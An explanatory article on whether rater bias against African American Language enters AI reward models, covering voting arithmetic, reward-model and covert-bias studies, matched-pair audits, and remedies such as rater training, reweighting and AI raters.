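Majority voting narrows the gap between dialects in safety ratings when a post is plainly harmless, but can widen it when the right answer is doubtful. Suppose each rater wrongly marks a plainly harmless post as toxic 10% of the time if it is in African American Language (AAL) and 5% of the time if it is in mainstream English. A majority of five raters will wrongly mark about 0.9% of the AAL posts and 0.1% of the others. AAL posts are now seven times as likely to be wrongly marked, up from twice as likely, but the gap has shrunk from 5 percentage points to less than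 1. If each rater instead marks doubtful posts as toxic 55% of the time in AAL and 45% of the time in mainstream English, voting widens the gap from 10 points to 19. A filter trained on majority labels would therefore get most of its dialect bias from the doubtful posts.

### What the calculation leaves out

These figures assume that raters judge independently. If the same idiom confuses all of them, five votes are little better than one. The figures also assume that each rater's probability is the same for every pair, that the reward model fits the labels perfectly, and that training reaches the best possible solution. Developers usually stop training earlier, which would leave the model below 88%.

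Real answers rarely differ only in dialect. Suppose the AAL answer is also clearer, so that 60% of raters with no dialect preference would choose it. Its clarity raises its relative reward by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and the bias against its dialect lowers it by 0.20. The AAL answer still has the higher reward, but the trained model gives it about 89% of the time, compared with 98% without the bias. A slight bias changes which answer scores higher mainly when the two are otherwise about equally good.

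The result also depends on how often the model answers in AAL before training, and few chatbots do so half the time. If the model starts out giving the mainstream answer in 95% of cases, training raises this to about 99.3%, and the AAL answer falls from one reply in 20 to about one in 140.

Raters can pass on a preference between dialects only if they compare answers written in different dialects. If a model writes both answers in mainstream English, as it usually does, a rater who dislikes AAL cannot reject an answer for using it. Her bias could still affect how she judges the content of the answers, for instance if one of them is condescending to a tenant who writes in AAL.

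### Dialect in 17 reward models

If raters do lean towards mainstream English, reward models should score African American Language (AAL) lower. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 publicly available reward models for this. They used RewardBench, a standard test set in which each request comes with a chosen and a rejected answer, and kept the 1,843 items that contained no computer code. Most of these were in mainstream English, so the researchers translated the requests and answers into AAL with two rule-based programs. One changes the grammar, for example by dropping "is", and the other changes the spelling to reflect pronunciation.

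The first test measured how often a model gave the chosen answer the higher score. All 17 models did worse on the AAL versions. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the fall was statistically significant in 12 models. The models were worse at telling a good answer from a bad one, not just favoring mainstream English, since both answers in a pair were in the same dialect. For example, one model scored a refusal higher than an answer that gave a number when the request for a partner's iPhone PIN was in mainstream English, but scored "1234" higher when the request was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

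The second test compared scores for the same answer in the two dialects. On the machine-translated text, all 17 models scored the mainstream version higher, with roughly medium to large effect sizes (0.44 to 1.03). The third test gave the models a request in AAL and compared their scores for a mainstream answer and an AAL one. All 17 scored the mainstream answer higher. In the landlord example, a model with this bias would steer the chatbot towards answer A, the formal one.

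The second test gave very different results on human-written text. Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts, mostly AAL tweets matched with human translations into mainstream English. Six models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine favoured AAL, and two had no significant preference. Most of the differences were small. When the team instead used a classifier to estimate how close each text was to AAL, nine of the 17 models tended to give lower scores to the texts closest to it, so there is some sign of bias even on this dataset.

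The two datasets are hard to compare. The tweets were not responses to a request, so the models had to score them without one. A program translated RewardBench from mainstream English into AAL, whereas people translated the tweets from AAL into mainstream English. A reward model that preferred original text to translations would therefore favour mainstream English in RewardBench and AAL in the tweets, as more than half the models did.

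The machine translations are also often poor, so the strongest evidence of bias comes from text that hardly resembles AAL. "The result of 45 divided by 9 is 5" became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", and one model gave a higher score to the wrong answer, "22.5". Other translations turned "inclusive" into "inclusify" and "manage" into "manned". AAL speakers who checked the spelling program for its developers gave it 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. The dialect classifier gave translated answers about a 0.10 probability of being AAL, compared with 0.06 before translation and 0.39 for the human-written AAL.

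It's also unclear whether a reward model should favour answers in AAL. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AAL speakers found a chatbot that used AAL less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Raters who choose the mainstream answer for a tenant may therefore be choosing what many tenants want. The fall in accuracy is easier to condemn, because nobody benefits when a reward model gives a higher score to an answer that leaks a PIN.

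### Associations before and after preference training

A finished model can also hold associations about AAL speakers that have nothing to do with which dialect it writes in. Valentin Hofmann, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri and colleagues introduced a way to measure these in 2024. It adapts an older experiment in which people hear the same passage in two accents and then describe the speakers. The researchers give a language model a tweet, follow it with words such as "He is", and record the probability the model assigns to a trait such as "lazy" or "brilliant". They do this for a set of AAL tweets and for the same tweets in mainstream English:

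association score = average of ln(probability of the trait after the AAL version / probability after the mainstream version)

If a model assigns "lazy" a probability of 0.004 after an AAL tweet and 0.002 after its mainstream version, the log ratio for that pair is ln(2), about 0.69. A positive average across pairs means the model associates the trait more with AAL. Because the tweets contain no mention of race, researchers call this a covert bias. To measure overt bias, they replace the tweets with explicit labels such as "Black" and "White".

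Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, report that Hofmann's team found the strongest covert biases in models trained with RLHF. Those models differed in many other ways, so the comparison could not show that preference training was responsible. Barnhart and colleagues therefore measured the same models before and after training. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, and trained it with three preference methods on Anthropic's 2022 preference dataset.

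Before training, Llama 3 associated both very unfavourable and very favourable traits with AAL, and neutral traits with mainstream English. This pattern changed little after training, whichever method was used. Results were similar with a second starting model (Mistral), two other preference datasets, and three passes through the data instead of one. Overt associations changed more easily, but in every model the five traits most strongly linked to African Americans by name were unfavourable on average.

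The covert bias changed slightly. After direct preference optimization, Llama 3's association scores had risen by an average of 0.175. This means that the traits' probability after AAL, relative to mainstream English, had risen by about 19% overall (e^0.175 ≈ 1.19), although the favourable and unfavourable traits kept their relative positions. When the team first fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions, the rise was only about 5%. They also trained on nearly 75,000 of Anthropic's examples that an AI model had translated into AAL. The scores then rose by an average of 0.157, slightly less than with the original data, and the pattern remained.

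These experiments show that a covert bias can exist before a model is trained on any preference labels. They are a weaker test of whether biased raters could create one, because the original dataset contained little AAL and both answers in the translated version were in AAL. The team also trained only a small set of added weights, so training the whole model might have changed more.

### Where else the bias could have come from

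Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous quantities of text from the internet and elsewhere, is the most obvious alternative to raters as a source of bias. It can enter the policy formula through the starting probability, which later training changes but never discards, and through the reward, because developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model.

Christian and colleagues studied the second route by giving ten reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and having them score every word in their vocabulary as an answer. Models built on Meta's Llama tended to give higher scores to words about freedom and achievement, and those built on Google's Gemma to words about love and relationships. One developer had trained a model of each kind on the same preference data, and the top-scoring words were variations of "Freedom"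 for the Llama model and "Love" for the Gemma model.

The team then trained their own pairs of reward models, changing only the starting model or the data. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the difference between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed only during the first third of training. Removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. Another group's models still differed after more than 630,000, though that group used a training method designed to preserve abilities from pretraining.

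Christian's team did not test dialect, but the results for the 17 reward models include a small comparison of the same kind. Two of the models, one built on Mistral and the other on Gemma, learned from the same preference dataset. On the human-written pairs, the Mistral model slightly favoured mainstream English (0.08) and the Gemma model slightly favoured AAL (0.17). The raters can't explain this difference, because both models learned from the same labels. The models also differ in size, so the result is only a hint that the base model matters.

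AI-written labels are another possible source. At least two of the 17 reward models were trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which the answers were scored by GPT-4 rather than by people. Their accuracy fell by 5 and 6 points on the AAL text, slightly more than the average, and both gave higher scores to mainstream English on the machine translations. This result therefore doesn't directly require human raters who dislike AAL. GPT-4 could have passed on an association from its pretraining or from its own raters, since it was also trained with human feedback.

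A reward model may also do badly on AAL because its training data contains so little of it. Mire and colleagues ran their dialect classifier on the public preference datasets behind 13 of the models, and the average probability of AAL was between 0.05 and 0.08. A model trained on so few examples could make more mistakes even if no rater had rejected an AAL answer. This explanation fits the fall in accuracy well, but it fits the consistent preference for mainstream text less well, unless models give low scores to anything unusual, including misspelled words. Misspelling the mainstream answers to the same degree would test this. If their scores fell as far, the models would be reacting to odd spelling rather than to AAL.

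*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measured what labels contribute to a reward model by comparing a small open model before and after training on the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's dataset. The model's scores matched the human choice 57% of the time before training and 74% afterwards. *SEAL* also estimated how much particular features of a text changed its score. Harmlessness lowered the score by 0.85 points before training and raised it by 2.09 afterwards, while the bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The reward for harmlessness is about ten times the dialect gap in the example above.

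The same comparison suggests which labels a reward model fails to learn. In 26% of pairs, the trained model scored the rejected answer higher. An AI labeller also tended to disagree with the humans on these pairs. It agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed both before and after training, but on only 34% of those where the reward model had disagreed both times. Revel and colleagues attribute part of this to ambiguous or noisy labels. One rater's unusual choices may therefore have little effect, because they conflict with the broader pattern in the data. A bias that most raters share is part of that pattern, so the reward model is more likely to learn it.

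### Training on labels from known raters

The most direct way to test the fourth premise is to train models on labels from different kinds of people and compare the results. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to requests about gender, all drawn from the same set of 1,761 exchanges. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more so than White participants did.

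The researchers then trained separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. They repeated this with seven starting models. Training on women's ratings improved results on toxicity by 3.4 percentage points more than training on men's. Emotional awareness improved by 5.0 points more with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and by 4.7 points more with White participants' ratings than with Black participants'. In all three comparisons, the group that had judged the answers more leniently produced the smaller improvement, probably because its ratings gave the model less to correct.

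This is good evidence that differences between raters affect a model's behaviour. It doesn't show that unconscious associations affect it, since the groups may also differ in experience or values. Raters within each group also disagreed a great deal, with a Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44.

Ali and colleagues also varied how they combined the ratings. Keeping every rating, including those that conflicted, reduced toxicity about 53% more than keeping only the majority's. Their experiment shows that how ratings are combined can matter more than which group supplied them, but it did not measure whether majority voting enlarged a shared bias.

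Other research suggests that models learn mostly individual rather than group patterns from raters. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) fine-tuned language models to predict how particular people would label a text, using five datasets from American annotators. A person's age, gender or ethnicity was not enough to reproduce their labels, but examples of their earlier labels worked much better. This is compatible with the differences between Ali's groups, because groups can differ on average even when most of the variation is between individuals. The individual habits that the models picked up could include a rater's implicit associations, but also her politics or her reading of the instructions.

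Raters might also pass on traits through material unrelated to those traits. Researchers at Stanford tested this with preference data from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, using about 600 preference pairs per country, all from neutral conversations. They trained a small language model on each country's data, then asked the models survey questions on social and political topics and compared the answers with public opinion in the four countries.

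The models did not reliably match opinion in their own raters' country better than the other models did. The American and British versions differed slightly in style. The American one used more colons and a more varied vocabulary, and the British one used more questions, but the other 19 features the researchers measured did not differ reliably. A classifier correctly identified which of the two had written a passage 52.7% of the time. With only 290 passages, that is indistinguishable from guessing, though the researchers describe it as just above chance. The experiment used a very small model, few labels and one trained model per country, so it could easily have missed a weak effect, and the differences in style might have come from the randomness of training.

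The Stanford researchers were partly inspired by a 2025 study in which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one model's preference for owls could pass to another model through lists of numbers that never mentioned owls. But the effect appeared mainly when both models came from the same starting model, which suggests that it depends on their internal similarity. A human rater shares no starting model with a chatbot, so this result is more relevant to labels from AI judges than to those from people.

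Nobody appears to have trained a reward model on labels from raters whose implicit associations they had measured. The obvious experiment would train one model on labels from people with high IAT scores and another on labels from people with low scores, using the same pairs and starting model. The difference between the models might be small even if the bias were large. Suppose raters pick the mainstream answer 55% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points across raters, and IAT scores correlate with these percentages at 0.13, the figure from Oswald's meta-analysis for explicit judgements about people. Raters one standard deviation above the average IAT score would then pick the mainstream answer about 55.5% of the time, and raters one standard deviation below would pick it about 54.5% of the time. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the two trained models would give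 that answer about 90% and 86% of the time.

The comparison would show a 4-point difference but not the bias that both groups share, which moved both models by more than 35 points. To measure the shared bias, the researchers would also need a third model that learned no preference between the dialects. They could train it on the same pairs with each label entered twice, once as the rater gave it and once with the dialects of the two answers swapped.

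## How to test for and reduce unconscious bias in a rater pool

A developer can use a matched-pair audit to check whether a pool of raters treats a social group unfairly, without testing anyone's attitudes. Raters judge two versions of the same text that differ only in a cue to the group, such as a name or a dialect. If they mark one version as toxic more often than the other, the cue caused the difference.

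### Running a matched-pair audit

To test raters for dialect bias, a developer could collect 40 harmless posts in African American Language (AAL) and have AAL speakers rewrite each one in White Mainstream English. Each rater sees one version of each post, 20 in each dialect, mixed into her normal queue so that she doesn't notice the test. Half the raters see one set of versions, and the other half see the opposite set. To audit preference labels, the developer could keep both answers the same and change the user's message. If a tenant's name changes from Latonya to Meredith, raters have no good reason to prefer a different answer.

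Good pairs are hard to write. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives examples scored by Perspective, an automated toxicity filter from Google's parent company. Perspective scored "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95% and "I saw him yesterday" at 6%, although the two mean the same thing in AAL. But only the first contains a swear word, so a rater who dislikes swearing in any dialect would also treat them differently. Adding a mainstream version that swears would help separate dislike of swearing from bias against the dialect.

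An audit doesn't need many raters. Suppose raters wrongly mark 15% of the AAL versions as toxic and 10% of the mainstream ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, the developer needs about 680 labels for each version. If 35 raters each judged 20 posts in each dialect, they would supply 700 labels per version. To detect the same gap in one rater's work, the developer would need her to judge all 1,360 posts. If she judged only 20 in each dialect, the margin of error on her gap would be about 20 percentage points. The audit, like the Implicit Association Test (IAT), is therefore better suited to measuring bias in a pool than in an individual rater.

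An audit can also detect a bias that every rater shares, because it compares ratings of two versions of a text instead of comparing raters with each other. However, it doesn't show whether a gap comes from open dislike, an unfamiliar idiom, a crude word list or an association the raters would disown, and the remedy depends on the cause.

### A study that could show whether the bias is unconscious

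To find out, the developer would have to combine the audit with tests of attitudes and awareness.

1. Raters label the matched posts as part of their normal work.
2. A few days later, they predict their IAT scores, take the IAT, and answer questions about their attitudes to speakers of both dialects.
3. At the end, they learn about the matched posts and estimate how differently they treated the two versions.

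The delay matters because raters who have just taken a race test may guess the purpose of the study and overcorrect. In *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, Lai, Skinner and colleagues (2016) studied American and Canadian students over two sessions. Of the 1,021 who completed the first session, 872 came back, after an average of 3.28 days. One university's students received both links at once by mistake, and the researchers excluded 14 people who took the sessions in the wrong order. A developer should send each rater the second link only after they complete the first session.

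The main analysis would be a regression across raters:

gap in labels = a + b × IAT score + c × stated attitudes + error

The gap is how much more often a rater marks the AAL versions, and b shows whether her IAT score predicts the gap after controlling for her stated attitudes. An editorial, *Twenty Years After Implicit Association Test*, concludes that the IAT predicts almost nothing beyond what self-report does, so b may well be close to zero. But b could also be overestimated, because a short questionnaire measures stated attitudes imperfectly. Controlling for it removes only part of their influence, and the IAT may pick up the rest. The study should therefore ask several questions per attitude scale, whereas Sap and colleagues asked their 173 raters only one.

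The developer should publish the analysis plan before collecting any data. Otherwise the researchers can try several rules for excluding raters or posts and report whichever gives a positive result. Lai and colleagues registered their plan in advance, and the journal's reviewers checked a version of it.

Strong evidence of unconscious bias would require a positive b and raters who could not tell that they had treated the versions differently. Raters who estimated their own gaps accurately would know about the bias, whatever their IAT scores. Even if both conditions were met, the study would not prove that the association caused the gap, because it would not change anyone's associations.

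### How many raters the study needs

For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual 5% significance level, the number of raters is approximately:

n = (2.8 / artanh(r))² + 3

The function artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, and artanh(r) is almost equal to r when the correlation is small. Detecting a correlation of 0.10 requires about 780 raters, and detecting one of 0.20 requires about 190. If raters dropped out at the same rate as the students, the developer would have to recruit about 920 people to finish with 780. The table applies the formula in reverse to groups of known size.

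| Group | Raters | Smallest correlation with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT | About 40 | 0.43 |
| Raters of the 350 provoked chatbot conversations | 104 | 0.27 |
| Anthropic's red-teamers in 2022 | 324 | 0.16 |
| Scale AI's workers in the Philippines | Over 10,000 | 0.03 |

A pool like OpenAI's would be too small to detect a correlation of 0.13, the figure from Oswald's meta-analysis, but a large data platform would have enough raters. Researchers could also recruit online. *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* had more than 1,200 participants, who took an average of 17 minutes and received $2.50 each. At that rate, paying 920 people for one short session would cost about $2,300 before fees.

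These numbers hold only if the study measures each rater's gap precisely, which takes many posts. Suppose raters' true gaps have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points and correlate at 0.20 with their IAT scores. If each rater judged 20 posts in each dialect, random variation in her labels would reduce the observed correlation to about 0.07, and the study would need about 1,500 raters. With 200 posts in each dialect, the observed correlation would be about 0.15, and 330 raters would be enough.

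### Telling raters about the author's dialect

A developer who has found a gap can try to close it without knowing the cause. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found such a gap in a classifier they had trained on a widely used dataset of tweets. It wrongly flagged 46% of the inoffensive AAL tweets as offensive, compared with 9% of those in White-aligned English.

They took 1,351 tweets from two such datasets and collected five new labels for each under three conditions, with different Mechanical Turk workers in each. The control group saw only the tweet. The dialect group also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, with instructions to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The race group's instructions encouraged workers to consider the author's likely racial background. Everyone answered two questions about each tweet, and the table shows how often they answered "yes" for AAL tweets.

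| Question | Control | Dialect | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does it offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

The fall on the first question was significant in both groups. On the second, only the race group differed significantly from the control group.

All three groups judged the same tweets, so the information about the author must have made the difference. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) rightly concludes that part of the problem lies in annotation rather than in the text, but it leaves open what was wrong with the annotation. The information may have helped workers recognise harmless idioms. Or, as the researchers acknowledge, it may have made the workers, three-quarters of whom were White, afraid of seeming prejudiced.

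The new labels may not be more accurate either. The sample included tweets from toxic categories as well as harmless ones, so workers may have become more lenient towards real abuse. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) also warns that such information can sometimes strengthen raters' implicit biases instead of suppressing them. The dialect estimate is also a poor guide to race, since it correlated at only 0.21 with whether tweet authors described themselves as African American.

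This is still the most direct evidence for any of the remedies, because the information changed real raters' labels. A developer who adopts this remedy should repeat the matched-pair audit afterwards and include some abusive AAL posts. If the remedy worked, raters should flag fewer of the harmless posts than before but just as many of the abusive ones.

### Implicit bias training

Employers often respond to concerns about unconscious bias with training. The best evidence on short exercises comes from a contest described in *Research contest reducing implicit racial biases*, from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Research teams submitted online exercises that took less than five minutes, and the organisers tested them on 17,021 people. According to Lai and colleagues, nine of the 18 exercises lowered race IAT scores immediately, including a sham that the organisers had added.

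The most effective exercise had participants imagine that a White man attacked them and a Black man rescued them, and it lowered their IAT scores by about half a standard deviation. But the instructions also told participants to keep the story in mind during the test, so they may have learned to lower their scores without losing the association. The success of the sham also suggests this.

Lai and colleagues then tested the nine exercises on 6,321 people. All nine lowered scores immediately, but none had an effect when people were retested several hours to several days later. The exercises also didn't change people's stated racial preferences. A rater who did one would probably return to her old score within days.

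Longer training might do better, but few researchers have checked. Of 585 experiments in an early version of Forscher's meta-analysis, only 22 tested people after the first session. Nine of those found a lasting change, seven found none, and six had mixed results. In 2012, Patricia Devine and colleagues reported that students who attended a bias workshop had lower IAT scores one and two months later. When Forscher, Devine and others repeated the experiment with 292 students in 2017, scores fell just as much in the control group.

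Even a lasting change in scores might not affect labels, because the final version of Forscher and Lai's meta-analysis found that changes in scores did not account for changes in behaviour. A developer should therefore judge training by the gap in the labels, not by raters' opinions of the training. *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* found that the messages against gender stereotypes that people expected to work were not the ones that reduced bias. Some messages reduced implicit bias in older men but increased it in younger participants, especially women.

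### Hiding group cues

Removing names from users' messages is a sensible precaution when the name is irrelevant to the answer, because raters can't react to a name they don't see. Hiding a dialect is much harder, because the dialect is part of the text. A developer could translate every post into mainstream English before raters see it, but a poor translation could remove a real threat or add a false one.

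Hiding the speaker's identity can also make raters less accurate, because some words are insults from outsiders but friendly greetings within a group. The 2019 experiment suggests that raters flag too many AAL posts partly because they know too little about who wrote them. If so, hiding more about the writer would lead raters to wrongly flag even more of these posts.

Another approach is to hide the cues from the model instead of the rater. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) does this with adversarial training. One part of the system learns to predict whether a post is abusive, and a second learns to predict the post's dialect from the first part's internal representation of it. Training rewards the first part for predicting the abuse labels while preventing the second from identifying the dialect. The paper reports fewer false alarms on AAL text with little loss of overall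 accuracy. The method works with existing labels, but the developer must know which cue to hide. If AAL posts in the dataset really are abusive more often, hiding the dialect also removes some useful information.

### Tighter guidelines

The wording of a question can greatly affect labels. In the control group of the 2019 experiment, workers said that 42.5% of the AAL tweets could offend someone but only 26.9% offended them personally. That difference of nearly 16 points is larger than the effect of telling workers about dialect or race.

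There is also evidence that instructions can change preference labels. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) found that training people, or changing the question they were asked, could bring their choices closer to what a chosen mathematical model predicts. The tasks involved a series of decisions, not judgements about social groups, so the result shows that guidelines can steer raters but not that guidelines reduce prejudice.

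A guideline about specific threats gives raters less room to act on vague unease. But if a strict rule is mistaken, as a ban on the word "ass" would be, raters will repeat the mistake on every post. The developer can test a new guideline on a few dozen matched pairs before giving it to the whole pool.

### Broader pools

*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports that people who don't speak AAL are overrepresented on Mechanical Turk, and that raters unfamiliar with the dialect are more likely to label posts in it as racist. Recruiting more AAL speakers should help with misread idioms, but it may do less about a negative association that AAL speakers share. The paper also cites evidence that experts and crowd workers have similar biases when they label hate speech, so hiring experts instead may not solve the problem.

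Recruitment alone changes few labels if the developer still takes a majority vote. If 13% of the pool speaks AAL and three random raters judge each post, AAL speakers will be in the majority for only about 5% of posts. Sending AAL posts to raters who speak the dialect would make a much larger difference with the same number of hires.

### Modelling raters separately

Developers can also keep each rater's labels separate and train a model to predict how each rater would label a new post. They can then choose how much weight to give different raters instead of accepting the mix the labelling company supplied. This makes the weighting visible, but someone still has to decide what it should be.

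Some researchers have instead estimated how reliable each rater is. The standard formula for preference labels can include a rationality parameter, β:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

When β is zero, the rater chooses at random, and when it is large, she nearly always chooses the answer with the higher reward. Developers usually give everyone the same β. Giving each rater her own β would reduce the influence of careless raters, but it could increase the influence of prejudiced ones. A rater who always rejects AAL answers is consistent, and she will also appear reliable if most of her colleagues lean the same way.

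### Giving suspect labels less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary β from one label to the next. An AI judge estimates the probability, D, that bias influenced the rater's choice, and a formula turns this estimate into a weight:

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (θ − D)))

The threshold θ sets how suspicious a label must be before it loses much of its weight, and k sets how sharply the weight falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a label with D = 0.2 has a weight of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 has a weight of 0.05. One trusted label therefore outweighs three suspect ones at the start of training, when the two answers have similar rewards.

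The researchers tested this on questions designed to trigger reasoning errors, such as judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. They simulated raters, with three-quarters of the labels favouring the biased answer. On the larger of two datasets, a small open model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training, 1.8% after ordinary training on the biased labels, and 67.6% after training with the variable weights.

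The method depends heavily on how well the judge detects bias. Accuracy improved by more than 80 percentage points over ordinary training when the judge identified the more biased answer over 85% of the time, but by one point at most when it did so less than 55% of the time. Horter and colleagues also used 20 examples with known answers for each type of bias to find where the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its verdicts there.

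None of this tests bias against social groups, because the researchers deliberately excluded examples of stereotyping. Extending the method to that bias would be difficult, because a logic problem has a correct answer, whereas a rater who prefers formal English for the tenant may have a good reason. The judge would have to detect prejudice from a single choice, even though people often make the same choice for different reasons.

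The method could also overcorrect. Suppose 55 of 100 raters choose the mainstream answer for the tenant and 45 choose the AAL one. If the judge gives every mainstream choice a D of 0.8 and every AAL choice a D of 0.2, the AAL answer starts with about 16 times as much total weight. Training would then replace a slight bias against AAL with a strong bias towards it. A matched-pair audit can measure the average effect of dialect across many labels, and that average is a safer basis for a correction than guesses about individual raters.

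### Replacing people with AI raters

AI raters cost far less than people and don't get tired or worry about seeming prejudiced, but they can have stereotyped associations even if they pass a standard bias test. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, first gave GPT-4 three such tests. One test used questions about people that couldn't be answered from the information given, and GPT-4 correctly declined to guess 98% of the time.

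They then tested eight models, including GPT-4 and two Claude 3 models, for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The word association test gives a model a list of words and tells it to write one of two names or groups after each. For instance, it might have to write "Julia" or "Ben" after words about weddings and offices. The score is:

bias = (share of Julia's words that are about weddings) + (share of Ben's words that are about offices) − 1

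Suppose there are seven wedding words and seven office words. If the model gives Julia six wedding words and two office words, Ben gets the other wedding word and the other five office words. The score is 6/8 + 5/6 − 1, or about 0.58. Zero means no bias, and 1 means that the words match the stereotype perfectly. In one example, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones.

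A second test had the models make decisions, such as whether Julia or Ben should lead a workshop on weddings while the other led one on management. Across both tests, Bai and colleagues used 33,600 different prompts. On average, the models showed bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes in each test, although the bias in decisions was weaker. GPT-4 also largely failed to notice the bias when the researchers had it check its own answers, so using AI judges to look for bias in human labels may not work well.

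The associations also predicted GPT-4's decisions. Each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by about 2.7, enough to raise a 50% chance to 73%. But GPT-4 did both tasks within a single prompt, so its word choices may have influenced the decision that followed. That influence would be absent when a model judges answers for a developer, because it would not have just done a word association test.

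GPT-4 was less biased when it assessed one person at a time than when it compared two. If the same holds for AI raters, they might be more biased in preference selection, where they compare two answers, than in safety rating, where they usually judge one. But the eight models tested are now at least two years old, and newer AI raters may behave differently.

"Implicit" means something different here than in the IAT, which relies on people's response times. The models chose the pairings openly, and nobody timed them. Lin and Li (2025), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, call such bias "subtle, unconscious, and automatic", but the tests give no evidence that it is unconscious. Bai and colleagues use "implicit" to mean that associations are measured indirectly, and say that this reveals nothing about whether a model or a person is conscious of them. GPT-4 rejects a stereotype in answer to one prompt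 and follows it in answer to another, but this difference between two kinds of output doesn't require a hidden attitude that the model fails to notice.

If one AI rater replaces a whole pool, all the labels also share any bias it has, and collecting more labels from the same model will not remove that bias. But an AI rater is much easier to audit, because it can judge both versions of a post in separate sessions without remembering the first. At less than a cent per label, the 1,360 labels in the example would cost under $14, and the developer could repeat the audit whenever the model changed.
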